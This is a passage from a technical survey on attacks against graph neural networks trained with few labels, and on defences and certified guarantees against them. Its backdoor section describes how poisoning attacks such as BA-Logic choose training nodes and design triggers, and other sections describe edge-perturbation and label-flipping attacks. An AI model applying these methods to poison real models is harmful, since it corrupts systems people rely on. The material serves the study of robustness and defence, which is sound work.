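In *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026) attacked an encoder trained on two million molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The task was to classify whole molecules, for example as toxic or not. The attacker used projected gradients to search for harmful changes, altering up to 40% of the edges, the atoms' features, or both.

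The scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a negative one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Averaged over seven datasets, edge changes lowered GPF's score from 71.4% to 64.4%, and the score of a fully fine-tuned model from 71.9% to the same 64.4%. Feature changes harmed GPF more, lowering its score to 56.5%, compared with 62.7% for the fully fine-tuned model. Training only a prompt on a frozen encoder, as GPF does, therefore gave no protection.

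These models had far more labels than a few-shot task provides, since each dataset contained between 1,427 and 41,127 molecules. Dataset size doesn't explain the damage. Edge changes lowered GPF's performance by 3.4 points on the smallest dataset, 15.5 on one with 1,478 molecules and 7.8 on the largest. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the lack of a pattern fits the earlier argument that attacks on an already trained model don't depend directly on the number of labels.

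The AGP defence trains the prompts on attacked molecules. It scored 72.4% when the attacker changed only edges and 68.9% when the attacker changed both edges and features, compared with 53.6% for GPF under the combined attack. However, testing used the same kind of attack as training, so a different attack might be more effective.

Zhang, Jiang and Tang also prove that suitable prompts can cancel an attack completely. If the attacker adds $E$ to a node's features, a prompt of $-E$ removes it. If the attacker deletes a link to a neighbour with features $x$, a prompt of $x$ can replace what the node would have received. For edge changes, the proof also requires a version of the adjacency matrix to be invertible. The proof shows only that such prompts exist. To choose them directly, the defender would have to know exactly what the attacker had changed, and is unlikely to learn this from a handful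 of labels.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer to the few-shot setting in *SA2GFM*. They pre-train separate encoders on graphs from several fields, then adapt them to a new graph that has only a few labels and may contain noise or an attacker's changes. They report that their method withstood both random noise and adversarial changes better than nine others.

The model also compares the average representation of the support nodes with the average of each source graph, and gives more weight to encoders from similar graphs. Suppose two source graphs have the averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the clean support nodes all lie at (1, 0), so their cosine similarities to the two sources are 1 and 0. If false edges move one support node to (0.5, 0.5), the two similarities become equal in a one-shot model. With five support nodes and one moved, the average is (0.9, 0.1) and the similarities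 are 0.99 and 0.11. A corrupted support node could therefore make a one-shot model choose the wrong encoder as well as learn the wrong class. This follows from the design, but Shi and colleagues did not measure it.

### Backdoors

A backdoor stays hidden until the attacker activates it, whereas the attacks described so far lower accuracy as soon as the model is in use. The attacker attaches a trigger, usually a small group of extra nodes, to some training nodes and changes their labels to a target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attacker can then make the model assign any node to the target class by attaching the trigger to it. The model still classifies nodes without the trigger normally.

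Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who can't change labels. This attacker can only attach triggers to training nodes that already belong to the target class. Existing methods work much less well under this restriction, because the model can recognise these nodes from their ordinary neighbours and has no need to learn the trigger. On Pubmed, the share of test nodes that the trigger sent to the target class was:

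| Training nodes with triggers | ERBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 38.4% | 71.1% | 64.2% |
| 200 | 22.5% | 38.9% | 71.4% | 64.1% |
| 300 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 71.5% | 64.2% |

Tripling the number of poisoned nodes made almost no difference. Even the smallest number tested would be impossible in the usual sparse split of Pubmed, which has only 20 labelled nodes per class.

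Their own attack, BA-Logic, chooses which training nodes to use more carefully. It prefers nodes of the target class that a clean model finds hard to classify, since the model has more reason to rely on a trigger there. For a node with probabilities $p_j$ for the different classes and $p_t$ for the target class, the score is

$$U=(1-p_t)-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

With two classes, a node scores 0.43 if the model gives the target class 90% probability and 1.19 if it gives 50%. A small neural network then designs a trigger for each chosen node. Training rewards the network for triggers that strongly affect the prediction and for triggers that produce the target class. Zhang, Ma and Dai report higher success rates than earlier attacks across a range of graphs and models.

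They also prove an upper limit on the chance that a trigger works:

$$P\le 2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_t-\mu_i\|^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the node's number of neighbours, $d$ the number of features, $S$ the largest size a feature can have, and $\gamma$ the trigger's share of the nodes that matter most for the prediction. The vectors $\mu_t$ and $\mu_i$ are the mean features of the target class and the node's own class. The limit falls as the number of neighbours grows, which matches the earlier finding that well-connected nodes are harder to attack. However, it is often too loose to be useful. With Pubmed's 500 features, it drops below 100% only for nodes with at least four neighbours, even if the class means are as far apart as possible and the trigger has no importance.

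Few labels might make such backdoors easier to plant. If the target class has only one labelled node and the attacker attaches a trigger to it, the model has no clean example of that class from which to learn that the trigger is irrelevant. However, the model might also do badly on ordinary nodes of the target class, which could expose the attack. This is conjecture, since none of the figures above come from a few-shot task.

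Prompts can carry backdoors too. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin et al., 2025) proposes such an attack, which Zhang, Jiang and Tang cite as a use of adversarial training to attack graph prompts.

### Comparisons still missing

Neither of the two studies that compare one-shot and five-shot learning on altered graphs shows how much accuracy is lost to an optimised attack. Wang, Cao and colleagues used optimised attacks but did not report accuracy on clean graphs, while Wang, Wang and colleagues reported clean accuracy but did not optimise their false edges. Measuring accuracy on the same tasks before and after an attack with Metattack or Nettack would show the loss.

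Neither study limited the changes to the support nodes. Their results therefore mix damage to the few labelled examples with damage to the queries and to earlier training. An experiment could separate these effects by changing edges around only one group of nodes at a time, although some edges would affect more than one group.

False labels in the support set of a graph meta-learner also need testing. Ding and colleagues placed their label errors in the training classes, where each error has little effect. With one shot, swapped support labels are certain to mislead the model, so the interesting cases are those with 3 to 20 shots, where one false label is harmful but may not be decisive.

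It is also unclear whether meta-learning or prompting makes a model more or less robust than ordinary training on the same few labels. Sadeghi and Giannakis included an ordinary GNN in their comparison, but only on clean graphs.

As with ordinary training, a fair test would start with a single labeled set and remove labels at random, going from 20 support nodes per class to 5 and then 1. The attacker would account for the adaptation step when choosing which edges to change, first with a fixed total number of changes and then with a fixed number per support node. If performance dropped more with fewer support nodes even under the second budget, label scarcity itself would be making the model easier to manipulate.

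## Defences that add labels or protect the ones there are

If scarce labels make a GNN easier to manipulate, giving it more labels or protecting the ones it has should help. Researchers can also test the claim this way, but a defence may work for other reasons, such as removing false edges, so its success alone doesn't show that the claim is true.

### Self-training, step by step

Self-training adds labels by treating a model's own predictions as if they were true:

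1. Train a model on the labelled nodes.
2. Use it to predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes.
3. Keep the predictions as pseudo-labels, either all of them or only the most confident.
4. Train a new model from fresh random weights on the true labels and the pseudo-labels.

The new model minimises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{v\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(G)_v,\,y_v\big)+\sum_{v\in V_P}\ell\big(f_\theta(G)_v,\,\hat y_v\big)$$

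where $V_P$ holds the nodes with pseudo-labels $\hat y_v$. On Cora, keeping every prediction adds 2,568 pseudo-labels to 140 true labels, so each true label has a much smaller direct effect on the new model. However, all the pseudo-labels come from a model that learned from those same 140 labels. If an attacker has corrupted that model, its errors become training data.

The class-mean classifier shows how this can go either way. Suppose each class has one labelled node, at 0 for class A and at 10 for class B. Six unlabelled nodes lie at −2, 0 and 2 (class A) and at 8, 10 and 12 (class B). False edges then move the labelled A node:

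| Labelled A node moves to | Boundary | Correct | Boundary after self-training | Correct after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 5 of 6 | 6.9 | 6 of 6 |
| 13 | 11.5 | 2 of 6 | 8.6 | 1 of 6 |

When the labelled node moves to 8, the only wrong pseudo-label belongs to the B node at 8. The three real A nodes pull the class A mean back to 3.2, which repairs the damage. When the labelled node moves to 13, class A appears to lie above class B, and four of the six pseudo-labels are wrong. Retraining then uses five bad examples instead of one, which makes the model worse. Self-training therefore needs a starting model that is still mostly right, which is less likely when labels are few.

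### Pseudo-labels from a clean graph and from a poisoned one

In 2023, Gosch and colleagues compared self-training, which uses pseudo-labels, with adversarial training, which uses freshly attacked graphs. They tested GCNs on Cora in the standard transductive setting, with an evasion attack that changed 10% of the edges. Most of the robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could reduce robustness, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. The results were similar for other models, datasets and attack strengths. Earlier papers had combined the two methods, so much of the benefit they reported for adversarial training came from the pseudo-labels.

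Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, suggest why adversarial training can backfire. Changing enough edges may change which class best fits a node, but the model is still trained to predict the original label.

The success of self-training here is weak evidence about label scarcity, because the pseudo-labels came from the graph before it was attacked. A model can memorise which pseudo-label goes with which node's features and then ignore the edges. This is why a more flexible GNN that Gosch and colleagues trained with both methods kept almost constant accuracy under severe attacks. In an inductive test on Cora-ML, where memorisation doesn't help, adversarial training cut the flexible GNN's loss of accuracy under attack to about a quarter of that with standard training.

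Under a poisoning attack, the defender has no clean graph to make pseudo-labels from. In 2022, Dai and colleagues tested ordinary self-training when 1% of the nodes had labels and Metattack had changed 15% of the edges. Self-training raised a GCN's accuracy only from 26.8% to 29.6% on Cora, from 13.2% to 15.0% on Cora-ML and from 26.6% to 28.8% on Citeseer. The starting model was wrong about most nodes, as in the example where the labelled node moves to 13.

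### STRG: pseudo-labels that ignore the edges

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with a method called STRG. It relies on their finding that Metattack changes edges almost only around the training nodes when these are few, so the edges among the other nodes are nearly clean. STRG works as follows:

1. Train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only node features, on the labelled nodes.
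2. For each class, choose the 80 nodes that the MLP assigns to it most confidently.
3. Train a GCN on these nodes and their pseudo-labels.

False edges can't mislead the MLP because it never uses them. The GCN then learns mostly from nodes whose surroundings the attacker left alone. These were the accuracies under Metattack with 10% of the nodes labelled. STABLE is a defence that repairs the graph using representations learned without labels:

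| Graph | Method | Clean | 5% of edges | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 83.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| | STABLE | 85.6% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| | STRG | 82.6% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 74.6% | 71.1% | 67.5% | 61.6% | 56.3% |
| | STABLE | 75.8% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| | STRG | 76.5% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

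STRG lost almost nothing on Citeseer and about five points on Cora, where the GCN lost 23. This fits the idea that more labels protect a model, since the GCN in STRG learns from 560 pseudo-labels on Cora instead of 248 true labels. But STRG also moves the training set away from the edges that the attacker changed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training on 248 pseudo-labelled nodes would show how much of the benefit comes from moving the training set alone.

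STRG may also work less well when labels are scarce, because the MLP has only the labelled nodes' features to learn from. Even with 20 labels per class, a network that ignored the edges did much worse than a GCN in the 2018 comparison. The MLP's most confident predictions should be more accurate than the rest, but they would probably become less accurate with one or two labels per class. STRG also has no protection against false labels, since the MLP would learn them and pass them on.

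### Pruning only around the training nodes

Instead of adding labels, a defender can protect the labelled nodes' surroundings. Two older defences, Jaccard and GNNGuard, use feature similarity to prune suspicious edges throughout the graph. Li and colleagues also ran versions that changed only the edges around training nodes, which leaves about four-fifths of Cora's edges alone. They again labelled 10% of the nodes and attacked with Metattack:

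| Edges changed on Cora | GCN | Jaccard, everywhere | Jaccard, training nodes only | GNNGuard, everywhere | GNNGuard, training nodes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| 5% | 76.4% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| 10% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 77.5% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| 20% | 60.3% | 73.1% | 74.6% | 72.0% | 75.9% |

With 20% of the edges changed, cleaning up about a tenth of the nodes recovered more than 14 of the 23 points the GCN had lost. This agrees with the experiment on one-way edges.

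Pruning the rest of the graph made the results worse, mainly because it also removed good edges. GNNGuard's local version was 4.1 points better on the clean graph and 3.9 points better at the largest attack budget, so the attack hardly changed its lead.

A defence can also help without adding labels or singling out the labelled nodes. Li and colleagues changed the GCN's averaging to give neighbours with many links more weight instead of less, because attackers tend to avoid such nodes. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, this raised accuracy from 60.3% to 69.6%, though it lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 0.8 points. The GCN's vulnerability therefore also comes partly from its fixed averaging rule.

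### RS-GNN: cleaning and adding edges

When labels are scarce, pruning edges leaves even fewer nodes close enough to a labelled node to take part in training. Dai and colleagues found that, with 1% of the nodes in Citeseer labelled, adding random edges until the number of edges tripled reduced the share of nodes left out of training from about 80% to 30%. Their defence, RS-GNN, therefore adds edges as well as removing them.

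A small network turns each node's features into a vector $z_i$ and gives every candidate edge the weight

$$w_{ij}=\max(0,\ z_i^\top z_j)$$

RS-GNN trains a network to weight candidate edges, which are the existing edges and the pairs of nodes with the most similar features. The network learns to give high weights to existing edges between similar nodes and low weights to pairs without an edge. RS-GNN then drops candidates with weights of 0.1 or less and trains a GCN on the rest. The network computes the weights from features alone, because a GCN would spread the effect of false edges. When Dai and colleagues used a GCN to compute the weights, it did much worse.

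RS-GNN also uses strong edges as a partial substitute for labels. If an edge has a weight above 0.8, training adds a penalty of

$$w_{ij}\,\|\hat y_i-\hat y_j\|^2$$

for any difference between the two nodes' predictions. Suppose an edge has a weight of 0.9 and the predictions at its ends are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). The penalty is 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.45, which pushes the predictions together even if neither node has a label.

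These were the accuracies in 2022, with Metattack changing 15% of the edges. Pro-GNN is an earlier defence that also learns a cleaner graph:

| Graph (label rate) | Attack | GCN | Jaccard | Pro-GNN | RS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (1%) | None | 65.5% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 75.3% |
| | Metattack | 26.8% | 48.3% | 41.7% | 70.8% |
| Cora-ML (1%) | None | 72.4% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| | Metattack | 13.2% | 48.9% | 18.2% | 73.2% |
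| Citeseer (1%) | None | 64.8% | 62.2% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| | Metattack | 26.6% | 57.9% | 41.6% | 68.0% |
| Pubmed (10%) | None | 85.9% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| | Metattack | 73.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 86.3% |

The older defences did nearly as well as RS-GNN on Pubmed, where labels were more plentiful, but fell far behind on the other graphs when 1% of the nodes were labelled. Under Nettack, RS-GNN beat the GCN by 15 to 23 points at the same 1% label rate.

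Under Metattack, RS-GNN lost only 4.5 points on Cora while the GCN lost 38.7, even though RS-GNN had no more true labels. A model can therefore resist Metattack with about four labels per class, although having so few labels makes the GCN's weakness worse.

Dai and colleagues also varied the label rate on Cora from 1% to 6%. On the clean graph, RS-GNN's advantage over the other methods became marginal as they added labels, but under Metattack it remained large even at 6%. This suggests that a lack of labels was not the whole problem, though they tested a narrow range and kept the attacker's budget at a fixed share of the edges. The penalty that substitutes for labels did become less important at higher label rates, as its purpose would suggest.

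### CoLAT: training against false labels

STRG, pruning and RS-GNN deal with false edges. CoLAT, which Bissessur and colleagues introduced in 2026, deals with false labels. It looks for labelled nodes that disagree with their surroundings and keeps changing their labels during training:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Train a separate detection model that gives neighbours similar representations if their labels agree and different ones if they don't.
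3. Score each labelled node by how badly it fits with its neighbours.
4. Relabel the worst-scoring nodes with whichever other class most increases the classifier's loss, then return to step 1.

The share of nodes to relabel is 3%, 5% or 10%, depending on tuning. With two classes, changing a false label always restores the true one, but with seven classes the new label may also be false.

Bissessur and colleagues tracked how CoLAT changed the labels on Cora-ML after an attacker had flipped 28 of them, or 10%. CoLAT restored 10 of the flipped labels, changed seven to another wrong class and left 11 unchanged. It also changed 13 correct labels. The number of false labels therefore rose from 28 to 31, but accuracy increased from 66.7% to 78.8%. In another case, CoLAT improved accuracy without restoring any labels. The benefit can't come only from having more correct labels. A label that keeps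 changing is hard to fit, so CoLAT may work partly by reducing the influence of suspicious nodes.

Using the detection model only once, to correct labels before training, helped much less than the full method. With 20% of Cora-ML's labels flipped between two classes, it gained about one point, compared with 13 for the full method. When the attacker could flip labels to any class, one-time correction gained about 8 points and the full method about 26.

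If scarcity made false labels more harmful, protection might help most on graphs with few labels. The results with 30% of labels flipped show no such pattern:

| Graph | Training labels | Two-class flips: GCN, CoLAT | Gain | Any-class flips: GCN, CoLAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 60 | 35.2%, 76.4% | 41.2 | 49.9%, 71.1% | 21.3 |
| Citeseer | 120 | 33.2%, 42.9% | 9.7 | 41.0%, 59.4% | 18.4 |
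| Cora-ML | 140 | 46.3%, 53.4% | 7.2 | 35.6%, 67.4% | 31.8 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 90,941 | 47.4%, 61.8% | 14.4 | 20.7%, 24.9% | 4.2 |

The graphs differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, and the attack on OGBN-ArXiv was only approximate. Still, the budget here is a fixed share of the labels, and the class-mean calculation predicts that label scarcity has no effect under such a budget.

CoLAT depends on homophily. On Actor, a network where neighbours often belong to different classes, it scored slightly below an ordinary GCN under two-class flips, although it helped against any-class flips. Very sparse labels might also weaken the detection model. With 140 labels spread at random over Cora-ML, a labelled node has about 0.3 labelled neighbours on average, so there are few pairs of known labels to compare.

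### Attacks designed against the defence

Most of these results come from attacks planned against an undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and plans around it. For example, Li and colleagues pruned edges between papers whose word similarity fell below a threshold of 0.01 to 0.05. Two papers with 20 words each that share two words have a similarity of 2/38, or 0.053. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore add an edge between two such papers from different classes, and the defence will not prune it.

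The effect on reported robustness can be large. Mujkanovic and colleagues showed in 2022 that seven types of defence were all weaker against adaptive attacks than their designers had claimed. Li, Chen and colleagues ran the resulting attacks on each defence and on a version of self-training. Their score measures how far accuracy stays above that of an MLP across budgets of up to 15% of the edges. Zero means no better than the MLP, 1 means perfect accuracy, and a GCN that lost nothing would score 0.61 on Cora. The poisoning results on Cora include:

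| Defence | Attack planned against a GCN | Attack planned against this defence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Self-training | 0.45 | Not included |

SVD-GCN, which keeps only the broad structure of the graph, lost nearly all its advantage over the MLP. An attack planned against one defence can also work against another. Jaccard's score fell to 0.13 under the attack planned against GNNGuard, which also uses similarity.

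Self-training scored between 0.45 and 0.47 under every attack, but none of these attacks was designed against it. This version resembled STRG and also cut the edges between training and test nodes. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could get around this defence by spreading changes across the graph, but reported that this would make the attack much less effective. In the 2023 results, attacks that targeted the test nodes through fixed weights did almost no harm when 10% of Cora's nodes were training nodes, which supports their claim.

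A better-informed attacker could train the same MLP, predict which nodes will receive pseudo-labels and change the edges around them. This would be a harder test than spreading the changes. On Cora, a budget of 10% of the edges allows two changes for each of the 248 true training nodes but only 0.9 for each of STRG's 560 training nodes. The extra labels would then help by diluting the attack, as the argument about scarcity predicts.

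The other defences have faced different levels of testing:

| Defence | Attacks in the reported tests | Did any target the defence? | How an attacker might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning around training nodes | Metattack | No | Link training nodes to similar nodes of other classes |
| RS-GNN | Metattack, Nettack | No | Do the same, or alter the features that determine edge weights |
| CoLAT | LafAK and two attacks by Lingam and colleagues | No | Flip neighbouring labels together so that they agree |

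Attacks may become weaker when they are adapted to avoid a defence. Li, Chen and colleagues also built a defence against evasion attacks that learns to detect false edges, and they designed two attacks to avoid detection. Both became so weak that they failed even against an undefended GCN. The researchers therefore hypothesised that the most harmful edges are also the easiest to recognise, because they differ most from ordinary ones. They haven't proved this, and SVD-GCN's collapse shows that a defence can still fail if it looks for the wrong differences.

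## What can be proven when labels are few

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified. It equals clean accuracy when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows.

### Splitting the labels and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi developed the leading method for images, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2021. Gosch and colleagues adapted it to graphs. Against false labels, it works as follows:

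1. Put each labelled node in one of $k$ groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the node's features into a group number.
2. Train one model on each group's labels, in such a way that the same labels always produce the same model.
3. Let the $k$ models vote on the class of every test node.

An attacker who flips labels can't change a node's features, so a false label stays in its group and can corrupt only one model. The proof allows for the worst case, in which that model then votes for whatever class the attacker likes. The leading class loses one vote and a rival gains one, so each flip can cut the lead by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction is safe against

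$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips. The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ adds one to a rival with a lower class number, because such a rival wins ties. For example, suppose nine models vote and six choose class 1, two choose class 2 and one chooses class 3. The formula gives (6 − 2)/2 = 2:

| Corrupted models | Votes for class 1 | Votes for class 2 | Votes for class 3 | Winner |
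|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Class 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Class 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Class 1, on the tie rule |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Class 2 |

The lead is at most $k$ votes, when all the models agree, so the method can certify at most $k/2$ flips. More groups raise this limit but leave fewer labels for each model. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 1,000 groups leave 50 images for each model. The vote then has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flips.

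Suppose that each model needs about ten labels to be useful. The ceiling then depends on the number of labels like this:

| Labelled nodes | Groups of about ten | Most flips covered | Share of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 84 | 42 | 5% |
| 140 | 14 | 7 | 5% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 7 | None | None | None |

If each model needs $g$ labels, a vote can cover flips of at most $1/(2g)$ of the labels. As in the class-mean calculations, having fewer labels reduces the number of flips a vote can cover but not the share, until there are too few labels to split.

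### Four labels for seven classes

Gosch and colleagues argue that simple partitioning fails on graphs because both labels and edges are too sparse. If 40% of Cora-ML's nodes have labels, dividing them among 281 groups gives each model about four labels for seven classes. A model can't learn a class that is missing from its labels, and with four random labels and seven equally common classes, a given class is missing from 54% of the groups. Even if every model correctly classified test nodes from all the classes in its labels, only about 129 of the 281 votes would go to a test node's true class. If the other 152 votes were spread evenly over the six wrong classes, the vote would survive 52 flips instead of the theoretical 140. If they all went to one wrong class, the vote would be wrong before any attack.

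Gosch and colleagues labelled 30% of the nodes, or 843. With 80 groups, each model had about ten labels and used half of them to decide which stage of training to keep. The vote's clean accuracy was about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 groups it was just over 20%, and with more than 100, some groups contained no labels.

The same method can certify against false edges if the groups divide the edges instead of the labels. An inserted or deleted edge then affects one model. With 50 groups, however, each model gets about 160 of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes have no neighbours and the model does no better than an MLP. Because an MLP ignores the edges, its certified accuracy against false ones equals its clean accuracy for any budget. An edge certificate is therefore useful only if it beats the MLP:

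| Graph | MLP | GCN, all edges | Room for a useful certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 4.8 points |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 8.4 points |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 10.6 points |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | None |

The last column assumes that a vote can't be more accurate than the single GCN, which may not always be true.

PGNNCert, an earlier method from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, 2025), divides the edges or the nodes among several subgraphs. The paper reported stronger guarantees than previous certified defences, but when Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert with 60 groups, its certified accuracy was below the MLP's on every graph they tried. It also offers no guarantee against label flips.

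### Adding labels and edges to each group

The solution that Gosch and colleagues propose, ST-GPA, enlarges each group before training its final model. For labels, it begins with label propagation from the group's few labels:

$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\tilde A S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)Y$$

$Y$ holds the group's labels, $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and each row of $S$ holds one node's scores for the classes. With $\alpha=0.9$, nine tenths of a node's new score comes from its neighbours. The 50 highest-scoring nodes for each class become pseudo-labels. A GNN then trains on the enlarged set and adds 50 more pseudo-labels per class by self-training. On Cora-ML, ten real labels can grow to about 700 labels this way.

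The guarantee still holds because each group's pseudo-labels come only from its own labels and from the graph, which the label attacker can't change. A false label may produce many false pseudo-labels, but they all stay in one group and can change only that group's vote. Ordinary self-training on the whole graph doesn't confine errors in this way.

Label propagation works better than self-training as the first step, probably because it doesn't have to learn anything from ten labels. Ten pseudo-labels per class were too few to train the next model well, and 600 included too many errors.

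To add edges, ST-GPA trains a GNN on the group's few real edges and then links pairs of nodes that the GNN confidently puts in the same class. With 800 groups on Cora-ML, each model has about ten real edges, and the method can add up to 20 times as many edges as the whole graph contains, or about 160,000. Each model's training graph therefore depends almost entirely on node features and labels, which makes the models hard to attack with false edges. However, false labels or altered features would affect every group.

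With these additions, the votes reached clean accuracies of around 80% when only the labels were split, 76% when only the edges were split and 67% when both were. These splits usually used 80, 800 and 200 groups respectively, so the guarantees can cover at most 40 label flips, 400 edge changes or 100 label and edge changes combined. On Cora-ML, 400 edge changes are about 5% of the edges, the budget in many Metattack experiments. Only nodes on which nearly all the models agree could have a guarantee that large.

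On a two-class version of Cora-ML with very few labels, ST-GPA's certified accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could flip 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. The 66.5% figure has a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so it is only a rough estimate.

Protection against poisoned labels and edges together is much weaker on small graphs. Splitting both leaves so little data for each model that Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten groups, which limits the guarantee to five changes. On these graphs, ST-GPA raised clean accuracy by 15 to 20 points but certified hardly any predictions against even one false label or edge. Pubmed could be split into 200 groups because it had 5,915 training labels, almost a hundred times as many as in its usual sparse split.

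ST-GPA also depends on homophily. In simulated graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when the share was above 70%.

### Exact certificates for label flips

Voting provides a certificate for a group of specially trained models. *Exact certificates* can instead determine how the worst set of label flips would affect one particular kind of GNN. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues derived the first exact certificates for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

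They use a known result about very wide networks. As the layers of a network become wider, its training becomes easier to describe, and in the limit a single matrix, the neural tangent kernel, is enough. Its entry $Q_{ij}$ measures how much a training step on node $j$ changes the output for node $i$. With a suitable loss, training the infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with this kernel. For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, the model predicts the sign of

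$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C$$

for a test node $t$. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, and a smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation.

Suppose each class has three labelled nodes, and a test node has a kernel value of 0.4 with each node of class A and 0.1 with each node of class B. If $C=0.1$ and no kernel value exceeds 1, the regularisation is strong enough to hold every $\alpha_i$ at 0.1 whatever the labels are. The score is then 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.3) = 0.09, so the prediction is class A. Flipping one A label reduces the score to 0.01, so the prediction is provably safe against one flip. Flipping two A labels reduces it to −0.07, which changes the prediction to class B.

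With weaker regularisation, a flip also changes the other weights, because the model trains again. The attacker's problem therefore has the usual two levels, with training inside the search for flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the inner level with equations and inequalities that hold if and only if training has finished. They use 0-or-1 variables to rewrite the products of variables in linear form. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. If the lowest possible score still has its original sign, no allowed set of flips changes the prediction. Otherwise, the solution contains a set of flips that does.

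The program has three yes-or-no variables for each labelled node, so 20 labels need 60 variables and 140 labels need 420. The time to solve the program can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Gosch and colleagues, the method can handle at most 100 to 200 labels. Having few labels therefore makes this kind of proof easier, although it makes partitioning harder.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had used the same kernel approach against altered node features. Its method has to approximate part of the problem, so it can fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

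The label certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The outputs of finite networks approach those of infinitely wide ones as width increases, but the theory doesn't give the constants needed to calculate how wide is enough. A GCN of ordinary size may therefore behave differently.

### Which models held up

Most of the tests used two classes with ten labels each, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML lets the attacker flip one of the 20 labels. The first set of certificates treats each test node separately, which lets the attacker choose different flips for each one. With one flip on Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP (a GNN that spreads its predictions along the edges), 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP. With four flips, the attacker could change any single prediction of any model.

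A real attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole graph. Suppose that flipping label 1 changes only the prediction for test node P, and flipping label 2 changes only the prediction for test node Q. With a budget of one flip, neither node is safe on its own, but one of the two predictions will always survive. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also calculated collective certificates, which give the share of predictions that survive the worst single set of flips. These shares include predictions that were wrong to begin with:

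| Two-class graph | Model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |
| | SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| | MLP | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 35.6% | 29.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| | GCN with skip connections | 81.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% | 40.4% | 33.2% | 29.2% | 8.4% |
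| PolBlogs | GCN | 73.2% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |
| | SGC | 95.6% | 89.6% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 1.6% |

Skip connections pass information from an early layer directly to later ones. Each result is an average over five choices of labelled nodes, with 50 test nodes per choice. Many results have standard deviations of 5 to 10 points, so small differences between them mean little.

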